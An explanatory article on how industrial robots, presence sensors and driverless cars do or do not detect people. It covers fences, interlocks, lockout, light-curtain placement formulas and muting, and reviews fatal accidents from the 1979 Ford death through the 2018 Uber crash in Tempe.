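# Machines that injure people they cannot detect: robot cages, collaborative robots and driverless cars

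## What a machine can know about the people around it

Industrial robots, driverless vehicles and other powered machines can injure people when their controls do not respond to a person's presence. An ordinary robot arm repeats a stored program, so it makes the same movement whether or not a worker is standing in its path. One killed a man this way at a Ford plant in 1979. A driverless car continuously scans the road with lasers, radars and cameras, but these sensors do not always prevent a collision. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 detected an object more than five seconds before the impact but never acted as if that object were a person crossing the road.

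Protections against these injuries range from steel fences to software that forecasts where a pedestrian will walk, and they differ mainly in how much the machine must know about people. Here, a machine knows something if a signal about it reaches the controller and can change how the machine moves. The main questions are whether safety in shared spaces requires either keeping people out or giving the machine a model of them, and whether the caged robot is a good analogy for AI built to know nothing about people.

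### How a programmed robot moves

In its robot safety standard, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" with at least three programmable axes of motion. The definition does not require the robot to sense its surroundings, and much factory work can be done without that ability.

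*Industrial Robots and Robot System Safety*, an older guide from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), describes the usual way of programming an industrial robot, called teach and repeat. A trained operator leads the arm slowly through its task, typically with a hand-held control. In one version, the controller records the position of every axis at least 60 times a second, then replays the record in automatic mode so that the arm repeats the same path. In a simpler version, the operator stores only separate points, and the arm's exact path between them varies slightly in ways that OSHA calls difficult to predict.

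In a basic installation, the arm's sensors measure the position and velocity of its own joints, not its surroundings. The controller compares those readings with the stored program and corrects any difference. A person in the way affects this process only by disturbing the joints' motion. If the arm hits a shoulder, the joint falls behind its programmed position, and a plain position controller responds by increasing the motor torque, up to the limit its makers have set.

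### From sensor data to braking

An automated driving system cannot replay recorded movements, because the traffic is different every time. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Tempe crash, explains step by step how one experimental system from 2018 turned sensor data into motion. Newer systems merge or reorder some of the steps, but the steps are still the clearest way to describe what went right and what went wrong.

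The car had eight radars, eleven cameras and one lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and had a range of over 100 metres. It took its initial plan from a stored map of the route. The software's first step was detection, which meant registering that an object was present at some position. Detection fails when a person is out of range, is hidden or gives too weak a signal.

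Tracking links successive detections of one object, which lets the software calculate its heading and speed. A system that detects a walking person in every scan but treats each detection as a new object can locate the person but cannot calculate their heading or speed.

Classification assigns the object to a category, which in Uber's software was vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". A system can mislabel an object even when the sensor return is strong and accurate, and the next step in Uber's design depended on the label.

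The software then predicted each object's path. It generated several possible trajectories from the object's past positions and a likely goal based on its category. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, would normally get the goal of continuing along that lane. An object classified as "other" got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it lay directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk got no explicit goal either, although the software might predict a crossing from their observed speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's category changed, the software stopped using its tracking history, so reclassification could ruin a prediction even when the sensors had never lost the object.

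The planning software compares the predicted paths with the car's own and changes speed or direction, usually gently, where they cross. Uber's engineers had written separate rules for sudden dangers because they were concerned that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. A situation counted as an emergency if it required deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or a change in deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The software then withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or until the human operator took over. If braking within those limits could still prevent the collision, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because it was not designed to brake hard only to reduce the force of an impact.

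At 45 mph, the top speed Uber allowed in its Tempe tests, a car that keeps to both braking limits needs about 42 metres to stop, and it travels another 20 metres during the one-second wait. If an obstacle was already too close for the permitted braking to prevent a collision, it is even closer after the wait, so braking could then prevent the collision only if the obstacle moved or the software revised its estimate. The car can therefore hit someone because of a braking rule even if every earlier step works. According to the NTSB, Uber changed the system after the crash so that it kept the tracking history of reclassified objects and braked to reduce the severity of a collision.

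People commonly describe all of these failures as "could not detect" or "could not see". Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn't Designed to See Jaywalkers*, for example, reports under that headline that the car's sensors did detect the woman. Smart Cities Dive reported the detection correctly but listed "pedestrian" among the labels the software had tried, when the NTSB found that it never applied that label. These errors are small, but they suggest different repairs. A better sensor does little to help a car whose software discards an object's history each time the label changes.

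### Hazards, safety functions and stops

*Safety of machinery* (2010), ISO's general standard for machine designers, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", where harm means physical injury or damage to health. A swinging arm is therefore a hazard even when nobody is near it. A hazardous situation is one in which a person is exposed to a hazard. Designers must assume that a hazard will sooner or later lead to harm if nobody takes protective measures, so they can't dismiss it on the grounds that people rarely go near it.

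ISO defines a safety function as any function of a machine whose failure can immediately increase the risk. The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines it similarly, as a function that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. A fault in a robot's welding program usually causes a bad weld, but if the circuit that should stop the robot at an open gate fails, production may continue as before and nobody learns of the fault until someone walks in. This is a good reason to require a stated reliability for such circuits.

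OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, the current version of the agency's guide, explains that an assessor determines the required level from the severity of the possible injury, the worker's exposure, and the worker's chance of avoiding the danger. According to the guide, a robot that moves slowly to protect people also needs a safety function that monitors its speed and makes sure it does not exceed the set speed, because the slow program is not enough by itself.

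A protective stop is an automatic halt that a safeguard triggers to prevent injury, for example when someone interrupts a light beam. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the standard for the robot arm itself, lists it separately from the normal stop and the emergency stop. An emergency stop begins with a single human action, usually pressing a button, so someone has to notice the danger first. A protective stop doesn't depend on anyone noticing, but it does need a sensor or switch, which may be outside the robot. The 2011 edition of the standard, as the OPC Foundation summarises it, required at least one protective stop function to which external protective devices could connect.

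A safe state is a condition, often standstill, that a machine enters when something goes wrong because its designers assume the condition is harmless. OSHA expects most robot installations to reach one automatically when a worker enters the guarded space. But removing power is not harmless for every machine. OSHA warns that loss of hydraulic pressure can let an arm drop on a worker, so some robots stop with the power on while a monitoring function checks that they stay still. Even a motionless arm may be pinning someone against a post, and a car stopped in a fast lane is a hazard to traffic behind it.

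### A ladder of knowledge

It helps to put the various protections in order of what the machine knows about the person.

| What the machine knows | Typical means | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A fence around a robot that runs its program | Any signal that a person is there |
| Something is there | Light curtain, pressure-sensitive mat | What the thing is |
| How far away it is | Laser scanner or other distance sensor | Whether it is a person |
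| It has touched something | Torque sensors in the joints | Any warning before contact |
| It is a person | Cameras or lidar with a classifier | Where the person will go |
| What the person will do | Tracking with path prediction | Certainty, since people change course |

Presence sensing, the second rung, detects objects as well as people. OSHA's definition covers a device that detects an intrusion by "workers, robots, or other objects". For a safety mat, Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* gives the minimum sensitivity as a 30 kg weight on a disc 80 mm across, anywhere on the mat, so a heavy crate will stop the machine just as a worker's foot will. This is mostly good for safety, because the device does not have to recognise people to protect them, but it also means the machine sometimes stops when nobody is there.

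A distance sensor measures how far away an object is, so a robot can slow down as someone approaches and stop before the person reaches it. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring. A proximity sensor only switches when an object comes within a set range.

Contact ranks above distance because the designer has to know more about the human body, even though a bumper switch is a cruder device than a laser scanner. In power and force limiting, the method that permits a robot to touch people, someone must determine beforehand how much force and pressure each region of the body can take. The settings therefore contain a good deal of information about human bodies.

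More information about nearby people does not always make a machine safer. A robot behind a sound fence has no information about people but injures nobody outside the fence, while a car that predicts pedestrians' movements can predict them wrongly. Many installations also combine two levels of information. For example, OSHA describes robots that run fast when no worker is near and otherwise slow to a speed at which contact would be tolerable.

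### Three senses of "model of people"

The phrase "model of people" covers three different things, and arguments about whether machines need one often slide between them.

A machine's model of the people around it can consist of fixed assumptions that the designer makes before the machine is switched on. ISO's robot standard refers to separate standards on how fast parts of the body approach a machine, how far arms and legs can reach, and the gaps needed to prevent crushing. *Safety of machinery* also says that designers should consider users' age, size, strength, dominant hand and impaired sight or hearing, as well as passers-by, who may be children with very little awareness of the danger. Designers should even foresee misuse that follows from "readily predictable human behaviour". These assumptions are reflected in the height of the fence and the position of the light curtain, but they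 give the controller no information about any particular person.

Such assumptions are reliable only to the extent that they fit the people actually present. The 2025 robot standards apply to workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults. A mat that responds to 30 kg is reasonable there. It would be a poor choice for a shop, because a small child could cross a mat that just meets this minimum without stopping the machine.

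A second kind of model is the learned category "person". Engineers train a classifier on labelled examples, and the machine applies it while running. The rest of the software uses the category to identify an object. The category doesn't include the object's direction of travel, and it may be right in one scan and wrong in the next.

The remaining sense is predicting someone's goals and movement. A crude prediction doesn't require a category. Whatever has moved steadily to the left for the past second will probably be further left a second from now, whether it is a pedestrian or a shopping trolley. Uber's software assigned goals by category, so it relied on assumptions about behaviour that its designers had fixed in advance, even though it was supposed to work out people's behaviour on the road. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians.

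Nearly every safeguard, even a plain fence, contains a model of people if fixed assumptions count as one. Whoever decides how high to build a robot's cage has to know how far people can reach, even though the robot inside has no information about them.

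## Fences and interlocks around industrial robots

Perimeter guarding means fences and similar barriers that keep people out of a machine's reach. People sometimes have to go in to clear a jam or teach the arm a new path, so the fence needs a gate. An interlock stops the machine when someone opens the gate and keeps it stopped while the gate is open.

### How a guarded cell works

A robot, the machines it serves and the fence around them make up a cell. The fence has to close the whole perimeter and be high enough, and far enough from the arm, that nobody outside can reach a moving part. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) cites a 1984 draft of the first US robot standard, which treats chains, ropes, railings and painted lines only as warnings. According to the draft, a more serious hazard may need a six-foot chain-link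 fence with an interlocked gate.

A switch on the gate keeps an electrical circuit closed while the gate is shut. Opening the gate breaks the circuit, which triggers a protective stop. A loose wire also breaks the circuit and stops the robot. A heavy arm takes time to stop, so some gates stay locked until it is no longer moving.

The gate switch alone is poor protection for someone doing repairs, because a colleague could shut the gate behind them. Anyone going in to make repairs should therefore lock the machine out by switching off the electricity, releasing any hydraulic or air pressure, propping up whatever could fall, and putting a personal padlock on the power switch. Everyone who enters adds a padlock and keeps the key, so nobody can restore power until the last person has come out.

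To restart the robot, a worker checks that the cell is empty, shuts the gate and presses a reset button that nobody can reach from inside. The reset allows the robot to start, but the program begins only after a separate command. Shutting the gate therefore can't set the arm moving by itself, but the worker must still see the whole cell before pressing reset.

Teaching a robot requires the arm to move while the operator stands near it, so the operator selects a manual mode that limits the arm to a low speed, conventionally 250 millimetres per second. The operator also carries a hand-held control, called a teach pendant, with a three-position enabling switch. The arm can move only while the operator holds the switch in the middle position. It stops if the operator lets go or squeezes hard, since a startled person may do either.

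### Three early deaths

Robert Williams, aged 25, died on 25 January 1979 at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. He is widely known as the first person to die in a robot accident, but the machine was not a typical robot arm. *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983), an Associated Press story in The Michigan Daily, describes a five-storey storage system in which one-ton carts on rubber wheels used mechanical arms to shelve and retrieve castings. Williams was up in the racks when a cart's arm hit him in the head.

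Accounts differ on why Williams had climbed up there. According to trial testimony in the AP story, the system was giving workers apparently wrong counts of the parts on the shelves, so someone asked him to fetch parts himself. *Robot Firm Liable in Death* (Kiska, 1983) gives the version of the family's lawyers, in which the machine was both malfunctioning and too slow. The Michigan Court of Appeals, in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), wrote that he had entered the third level to investigate a malfunction, and it dated the death to 26 January. His reason for being there matters because investigating a fault is maintenance, which is what a lockout is for, whereas fetching parts by hand is production work that managers might expect people to do with the system running.

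The family's lawyers argued that the machine should have had devices to warn workers that it was operating. Kiska writes that it worked "silently" and kept running for about 30 minutes while Williams lay dead, until colleagues noticed he was missing. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* reports the family's claim that the robot had no safety mechanisms. This appears to conflict with the court records, which mention a lockout system supplied by the manufacturer, Litton. Litton alleged that Ford had let Williams in with the lockout off and without the training Litton provided.

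In August 1983 a jury deliberated for two and a half hours and awarded the family $10 million against Litton, for negligence and breach of implied warranty. Litton later settled for less without admitting negligence, then tried to recover the money from Ford. The Michigan Supreme Court, in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989), refused, because Ford had never expressly agreed to cover such a loss and workers' compensation law generally protects employers from these claims. Litton therefore bore the cost of the settlement, although Ford controlled who went into the racks. The appeals concerned whether Ford was legally required to reimburse Litton, so neither court decided whether the lockout had been off.

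Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker, died on 4 July 1981 at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan, while checking a robot that had malfunctioned. Opening the safety barrier would have cut the power, but Urada went over it and then apparently switched the robot on by accident. It pinned him against a neighbouring machine, and his colleagues did not know how to stop it. *Beware of robots!* (1982), a New Zealand newspaper item based on a London report, described the accident as a robot going berserk in a Japanese car factory. The official investigation found that the workers were not familiar enough with the machines, and the plant put man-high fences around its two remaining robots.

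The best-documented of the three deaths happened at a Michigan die-casting company on 21 July 1984. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US research agency, sent investigators a month later. According to NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, a Unimate robot was taking castings out of a machine, dipping them in a tank and loading them into a press. Each cycle had 27 steps and took about a minute. A safety rail with an interlocked gate protected the area, but it had gaps of 32 inches at one end and 19 inches at the other.

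The operator, who was 34 and had 15 years' experience in die casting, either climbed the rail or walked through a gap. He had an air hose with him, so colleagues thought he was cleaning up scrap metal. The back of the robot pinned him against a steel post. The robot stalled against his chest but kept pressing, because its controller was still driving it towards its programmed position. A neighbouring worker heard the air hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes before coming to look. Rescuers could not free the operator with the first teach pendant and had to fetch another from a second robot. He died five days later.

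The company had installed the steel post as a safety device to limit the arm's travel if the robot went out of control, but the post created the gap in which the man died. NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), the alert that followed, adds that the back of the robot was outside the arm's working zone, so he had apparently assumed he was safe there.

NIOSH concluded that the major factor "may have been the behavior of the victim", since he had finished a robot safety course three weeks earlier and colleagues had warned him about going in. That describes his actions fairly but is a weak explanation of the death, because colleagues had already seen him inside while the robot was running, so the gaps were in regular use and warnings had not worked. NIOSH's first recommendation was a proper fence. The company then built one, and NIOSH reported that it made unauthorised entry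 "impossible". Sanderson and colleagues, writing up the same investigation, said only that it made entry more difficult, and Urada's death suggests that they were right.

They also compared the case with four deaths in Japan, one of which closely matches Urada's. In all five, an experienced worker went in to fix a problem, got past a safety measure, and was standing with his back to the robot when it pushed him against another piece of equipment. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, but later figures support part of it.

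### Where the rules came from

Guarding is much older than industrial robots. British factory law required fencing around mill machinery in the 1840s, and US federal rules from the early 1970s required guards or other safety devices on mechanical power presses. The *Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health* (1972), from Japan's Ministry of Labour, has a section on presses and shears, and its section on industrial robots was added later. The workplaces where the three men died already had some of this technology. Flat Rock had a lockout system, Akashi had a barrier that cut the power, and the die-casting company had an interlocked gate.

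The accidents did change how soon governments wrote rules specifically for robots. In Britain, a machine-tool trade association and the Health and Safety Executive had drawn up robot guidelines by 1982. Japan amended its ordinance in June 1983, two years after Urada's death. Nakayama, Matsuo and Saito, in *Labor Law*, a review of that year's legislation, attribute the amendment to a growing number of robot accidents and say it came "belatedly".

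The Japanese amendment set separate rules for three situations. While a robot was running, employers had to take measures such as putting up railings or fences. For inspection and repair, they had to take precautions such as stopping the robot, locking its operating switch and posting a notice. Teaching was allowed with the power on, but only under written rules on working speed and signals between workers. Someone also had to be able to stop the robot in an emergency, and nobody else was allowed to operate it. Nakayama and colleagues wanted the law to also require employers to interrupt normal operation during teaching, except for a trial run.

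The US Robotic Industries Association already had a draft standard in 1984, the year of the die-casting death, and the draft became ANSI/RIA R15.06-1986. The death therefore probably didn't prompt that work, but it led directly to the NIOSH alert, which recommended more than a fence and a gate switch. NIOSH also called for light curtains, motion sensors or floor sensors as a backup in case someone got past the barrier, barriers around posts that could trap people, and instruments that would let workers diagnose faults from outside the fence.

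ISO published its first robot safety standard, ISO 10218, in 1992. The American standard was revised in 1992 and again in 1999, when formal risk assessment became central to the process. ISO then split its standard into one part for the robot and another for the complete installation, and the United States adopted both in 2012. The 2025 revision keeps this division. OSHA has never issued a regulation specifically for robots. It publishes guidance and enforces its general rules on machine guarding and, since 1989, on lockout.

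Sanderson and colleagues mention a 1980s trend in some European countries towards less guarding, on the theory that fences create a false sense of security and that workers without them develop self-discipline. The die-casting death is evidence against relying on self-discipline, since the operator had recent training and repeated warnings.

### Who dies, and what they are doing

The most complete count of workplace deaths involving robots in the United States is in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023). The national census of fatal injuries at work had no code for robots, so Layne searched its written descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "laser guided", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. The search found 41 deaths in 26 years. Layne thinks this is probably an undercount, because some descriptions are short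 and may not use any of the search terms.

| Circumstance | Deaths | Share of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot was stationary, not mobile | 34 | 83% |
| Robot hit the person while moving under its own power | 32 | 78% |
| Description mentions maintenance | 24 | 59% |
| Description mentions a cell, cage or curtain | 10 | 24% |

The last two figures are minimums. Some accidents may have happened inside a cage that the description doesn't mention, so the share of people who died behind a fence may be higher than 24%. The maintenance figure is more informative. Seventeen of the 24 descriptions specify the kind of maintenance, and in 12 of these the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These are short, frequent jobs that interrupt production, rather than planned overhauls.

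Maintenance appears in 42% of the descriptions from 1992 to 2004 and in 73% of those from 2005 to 2017. The increase may reflect longer and more detailed descriptions rather than more dangerous maintenance. Each period of about five years had seven to nine deaths, while annual robot installations worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. This suggests that the risk per robot fell, although worldwide installations are a poor measure of how many robots US factories have and how many hours people spend near them.

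Nonfatal injuries differ somewhat from fatal ones. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) searched the severe injury reports that US employers sent to OSHA from 2015 to 2022 and found 77 robot accidents. Fifty-four involved stationary robots, which typically caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet.

Older figures from other countries also show many injuries outside normal production. Sanderson and colleagues cite a Swedish series of 36 accidents. Fifteen happened during repair, programming or setting up, and 14 during normal operation. In Japan, Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) found that robot accidents most often happened when people entered the working area for maintenance and inspection.

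Experts have disagreed about what causes robot accidents. In 1985 the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, blamed most of them on human error, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*. An ILO encyclopaedia article (2011) cites Japanese investigations that attributed more than half to faults in the control system's electronics and less than 20% to human error. A Japanese official's 1987 count, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots*, is closer to the encyclopaedia's account, because six of the ten deaths involved unexpected movements, such as a robot turning left instead of right.

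Part of the disagreement comes from asking two different questions, why the arm moved and why someone was in its way. A single accident can involve both a circuit fault that moved the arm and a worker's decision to step over a rail, especially if the worker went in because of the fault. A full lockout protects the worker because an arm with no power and no stored energy cannot move, whether the signal comes from a faulty circuit or a mistaken colleague.

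### The person who has to go inside

Perimeter guarding protects people by keeping them out, so it does little for someone who must enter. That person relies on the interlock, the lockout and colleagues' behaviour, any of which can fail while the fence is intact. In two of the Japanese deaths that Sanderson and colleagues describe, the robot had no signal that a person was there. In one, a worker started a welding robot while someone else was still within its reach. In the other, a man restarted a robot before he was completely out of the way.

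A stationary robot may also be waiting for a signal from another machine. NIOSH's investigators wanted training courses to stress this: "If the robot is stopped, don't assume that it will remain stopped". Layne describes the deaths of two workers. One was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started moving again. The other was on top of a robot, looking for tools, when the moulding machine it served began its next cycle. None of the deaths Layne recounts from field investigations involved a robot that workers had properly shut down and locked out.

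Lockout suits a long repair better than a jam that takes ten seconds to clear. OSHA's lockout rule exempts minor servicing during normal production if the task is routine, repetitive and integral to using the machine, and if other measures protect the worker effectively. Clearing a jam can be close to the limit of that exemption, and Layne's figures suggest that better alternatives to lockout would save the most lives in this task. Fixing the cause of the jams would help, as would a way to clear them from outside.

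For work inside the fence that requires the robot to have power, NIOSH recommended having at least a second person present who can switch it off. The early deaths show that this person needs to know how to stop the robot and free someone it has trapped. Urada's colleagues were present but could not stop the robot, and the rescuers in Michigan lost time on a pendant that did not free the man. Running the robot slowly gives people time to react, but Sanderson and colleagues pointed out in 1986 that nobody had yet determined by experiment what speed was safe.

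In November 2023 a robot at a vegetable-packing plant in South Gyeongsang province, South Korea, crushed a man in his forties to death against a conveyor. He worked for a company that installs such robots and had come to check that it was working properly. Early news reports said that the robot had mistaken him for a box of vegetables, and that version spread around the world.

Police gave the Associated Press a different account. The machine was a simple one that picked up boxes and put them on pallets, and an officer said it had clearly not confused a human with a box. Security footage indicated that the man had walked up to it carrying a box, which probably triggered the sensor that started the arm. Police were still investigating possible technical defects and human error at that point. If their account is right, the robot had no category for people, and its sensor was designed to start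 the arm when a box arrived, not to protect anyone nearby. Layne mentions a similar death in Nebraska, where someone unintentionally tripped a light sensor and a robotic platform crushed the operator.

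## Sensors that stop a machine for anything that enters

A worker who loads a press by hand may reach into it hundreds of times in a shift, and opening an interlocked gate each time would take too long. A presence sensor leaves the opening unblocked and stops the machine when something enters.

### Blocked light, distance and weight

A light curtain consists of two posts, one on each side of an opening. One post holds a column of infrared emitters, which flash in turn, and the other holds a matching column of receivers. If a receiver doesn't detect its emitter's flash, the curtain switches off its output and the machine makes a protective stop. A curtain's resolution is the diameter of the thinnest rod that interrupts it wherever the rod enters. As a rough guide, a resolution of 14 mm is fine enough to detect a finger, and 30 mm a hand.

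A safety laser scanner measures distance the way the lidar on Uber's car did, but across a single plane. An installer marks out a protective field, and the machine stops when the scanner detects something inside it. DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, classes these scanners as distance-measuring instruments and reports that installers sometimes make the fields the wrong size, partly because every measurement contains an error. DigiKey's *How Miniature Safety Laser Scanners Can Maximize Protection and Productivity* describes a simpler sensor, the pressure mat, as a matrix of mechanical switches that close under a person's weight.

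These devices compare blocked light, distance or weight with a threshold, and their output is either on or off. A box in the wrong place therefore stops the machine just as a person would. The German rules for transfer cars in *Laser scanner* require the car to stop before its solid parts hit "the person or the obstacle". Cameras can work this way too, and ISO 13855, the ISO standard on where to place safeguards, covers stereo cameras among other devices.

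A system that recognizes people has to pass nearly the opposite test. DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026) applies to cameras that warn the drivers of construction machines about people nearby. The tester puts a cylinder 40 to 50 cm wide in at least ten places, with and without a high-visibility vest, and the system fails if it ever reports the cylinder as a person, whereas a light curtain must detect a cylinder to pass its own test.

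Unlike a fence, a presence sensor doesn't physically block people, so it protects them only if the machine stops before they reach it. A light curtain is therefore no use on an old mechanical press that always completes its stroke once started. Presence sensors also can't hold back a flying workpiece, a danger that ISO 13855 does not cover.

### How far away the sensor has to be

The rule for placing these sensors goes back to a European standard of 1998, according to SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025), an interview with a standards expert at the sensor maker SICK. Its classic form, as in the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, is

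S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance between the sensor and the hazard. K is the speed at which a person or a hand approaches. T is the time from when something triggers the sensor until the machine is no longer dangerous, including delays in the sensor and the controller as well as braking. The person covers K × T in that time. C is the distance a part of the body can travel past the sensor before triggering it, and is added to K × T.

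For example, a light curtain with a resolution of 30 mm might guard a machine with a total stopping time of 0.5 seconds. For resolutions up to 40 mm, C = 8 × (d − 14), where d is the resolution in millimetres, so C is 8 × 16 = 128 mm. At a hand speed of 2.0 metres per second, a hand travels 1,000 mm in 0.5 seconds, so the minimum distance is 1,000 + 128 = 1,128 mm. Because this exceeds 500 mm, the designer may recalculate with a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, presumably because someone that far away has to walk to reach the machine. This reduces the minimum distance to 800 + 128 = 928 mm.

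If the brakes wear and the machine takes 0.1 seconds longer to stop, the light curtain should be 160 mm farther from the machine. The curtain will still pass a test with a rod, so only a new measurement of the stopping time would reveal the problem.

The third edition of ISO 13855, published in November 2024, uses new notation. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula as S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z, where D<sub>DS</sub>, the reaching distance, replaces C, and Z covers additional allowances such as measurement error. Both approach speeds are unchanged, and the reaching distance at a resolution of 30 mm appears to be unchanged too. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) gives a new formula for resolutions between 40 and 55 mm that starts at 208 mm, the same value the old expression gives at 40 mm. The example therefore still comes to 928 mm if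 the installation needs no additional allowance.

For three-dimensional sensors, such as a camera above a robot, the allowances matter more. DGUV gives an example with a response time of 0.3 seconds and a position error of 50 mm. If the sensor can detect an object 55 mm across, the required distance is 973 mm. If the smallest object it can detect is 70 mm across, it cannot detect an arm reliably, so the designer has to allow for a whole outstretched arm. The distance then increases to 1,450 mm, which takes up nearly half a metre more floor on every side of the robot.

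### People as constants

The numbers in the rule and in the sensor tests are a designer's fixed assumptions about people.

| Fixed value | What it represents |
|---|---|
| 2.0 m/s | A hand reaching forward |
| 1.6 m/s | A person walking |
| 14 mm | The thickness of a finger |
| 850 mm | An outstretched arm passing through a coarse sensor |
| 1,200 mm | Someone bending and reaching over a horizontal detection zone |
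| Cylinder 70 mm across | A leg |
| Cylinder 200 mm across | A body |

The factor of 8 in the classic formula is based on the shape of a hand. Each additional millimetre of resolution lets the hand reach 8 mm further before it blocks a beam. For resolutions between 40 and 55 mm, the factor is 12, because a forearm widens more gradually.

IEC 61496, the International Electrotechnical Commission's series of standards for non-contact protective sensors, uses cylinders as test pieces to check what a sensor can detect. ISO defines a detection zone as the zone in which the equipment detects "a specified test piece". An inspector tests a light curtain by moving a rod of the stated diameter through the beams and checking that the output stays off. For laser scanners and stereo cameras, DGUV gives 200 mm as the largest test piece that the standards allow for detecting a body. Makers of driverless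 trucks usually test with two cylinders. One stands upright and is 70 mm across and 400 mm high, about the size of a lower leg. The other is 200 mm across and 600 mm long and lies on the floor to represent a fallen person.

### When people don't fit the constants

ISO 13855 excludes running, jumping and falling, and covers only people aged 14 or over. A person jogging at 3 metres per second would cover the example's 928 mm in 0.31 seconds and reach the machine almost 0.2 seconds before it stopped. Someone who trips at the curtain may fall towards the machine faster than they could walk.

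The walking speed seems right for ordinary work. The approach speeds come partly from old studies of people feeding presses and similar machines, so DGUV's research institute checked them in mixed reality, with a real turntable and a virtual robot. Twenty people each completed two runs of 20 work cycles, and the results supported 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2.0 for hands. But the participants were doing a calm assembly task beside a robot that could not hurt them, so the experiment is weak evidence of how fast someone moves when lunging to catch a part.

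The institute measured crawling speeds of only 0.1 to 0.4 metres per second, far below the assumed walking speed, but a person who crawls may pass under the detection zone without stopping the machine. The 2010 edition allowed the zone to begin 300 mm above the floor. When the institute asked 43 school pupils aged at least 14 to crawl under an invisible zone at that height, 41 succeeded. At 250 mm, 30 of the 41 got through, but at 200 mm only one did. The new edition sets a limit of 200 mm for sensors that only detect whole-body access, and it allows 300 mm in industry only if a risk assessment shows that this is enough.

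Younger children may be small enough to crawl under a lower zone, and their thinner arms can reach further through a light curtain before blocking a beam. Like the robot standards, ISO's standard for driverless trucks, *Industrial trucks* (ISO 3691-4, 2023), does not cover machines intended for public areas, where children are likely to be.

### Muting: letting the pallet through

A light curtain across a conveyor would stop the machine for every pallet. Muting prevents this by automatically suspending the curtain while material passes. In a common arrangement, two extra photocell beams cross near the curtain. A loaded pallet is wide enough to break both at almost the same time, and the controller mutes the curtain until the pallet has gone through. A person walking in should break one beam noticeably before the other, so the curtain stays active.

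The photocells respond to width and timing, and neither they nor the curtain can tell a pallet from a person. Someone who walks close behind a pallet may get through while the curtain is off. Machine Building's *Light curtain options for high efficiency pallet handling* lists ways to distinguish the two more reliably, such as checking the order in which the sensors respond, limiting how long muting can last, and reading a bar code or radio tag on the load. People can also trigger muting deliberately. Food Processing's *Muting in practice* describes systems that, against the rules, use the pallet itself as the trigger, so anyone could disable the curtain by placing an empty pallet in it.

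Where an approaching forklift mutes the curtain, a person on foot may follow it in, assuming that the forklift has tripped the curtain and stopped the machine. The sensor-industry site Sens2B reports that a draft revision of the European standard for palletisers, the machines that stack goods on pallets, no longer permits this arrangement.

A worker at an ice cream factory in Massachusetts died on 16 March 2004 in a machine that left its light curtain off for too long. NIOSH's *Worker Killed when Caught Inside a Palletizer Hoist Area* (2007) describes a hoist with a fixed cage on three sides and a light curtain on the fourth, where full pallets came out. The curtain switched off when a full pallet was ready to leave and stayed off until the next empty pallet was in position. If the empty pallet was broken or crooked, the machine's photocells sometimes failed to detect it. The hoist then stood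 still with the curtain off, and the operator walked in to straighten the pallet.

Nobody saw the accident, but the 45-year-old operator had apparently gone in to move the pallet. When he moved it, the photocells detected it, which switched on the curtain and raised the hoist at the same time. The curtain could not protect him because he was already past it. The hoist crushed him against the plate above before a colleague reached an emergency stop.

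A stricter muting design would have turned the curtain off only while the full pallet passed. On this machine, a crooked pallet kept the curtain off and gave the operator a reason to go in. The company later planned a second curtain, so that one of the two would always be on, and made a pole for straightening pallets from outside.

### Starting again with someone inside

Even a light curtain that is always on at the entrance detects a person only while they are crossing it. Once they have stepped through, the beams are clear again and the machine can be reset with them still inside. A mat or scanner covering the whole floor inside would keep detecting them.

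SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes a death of this kind on 2 December 2024. An 18-year-old entered a robot enclosure to clean a sensor, and sensors at the entrance stopped the robot. A colleague who did not know he was inside then reset it from the control panel. The headline attributes the stop to a door interlock, while the text attributes it to the entrance sensors. In either case, the safeguard detected his entry, but nothing detected that he was still inside.

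Detecting a person doesn't always prevent an injury. *A day in a life* (Fridlyand, 2011) describes an accident in Ontario in which a machine operator had both hands among the knives, pulling at jammed stock, when he asked a colleague to reset the light curtain and run the machine. The machine cut off eight of his fingers. Fridlyand, whose company had recently upgraded the machine, writes that the system met every applicable standard, and the provincial labour ministry allowed the factory to use it again the next morning. A personal reset key was supposed to prevent this kind of accident, but the operator had left his in the machine.

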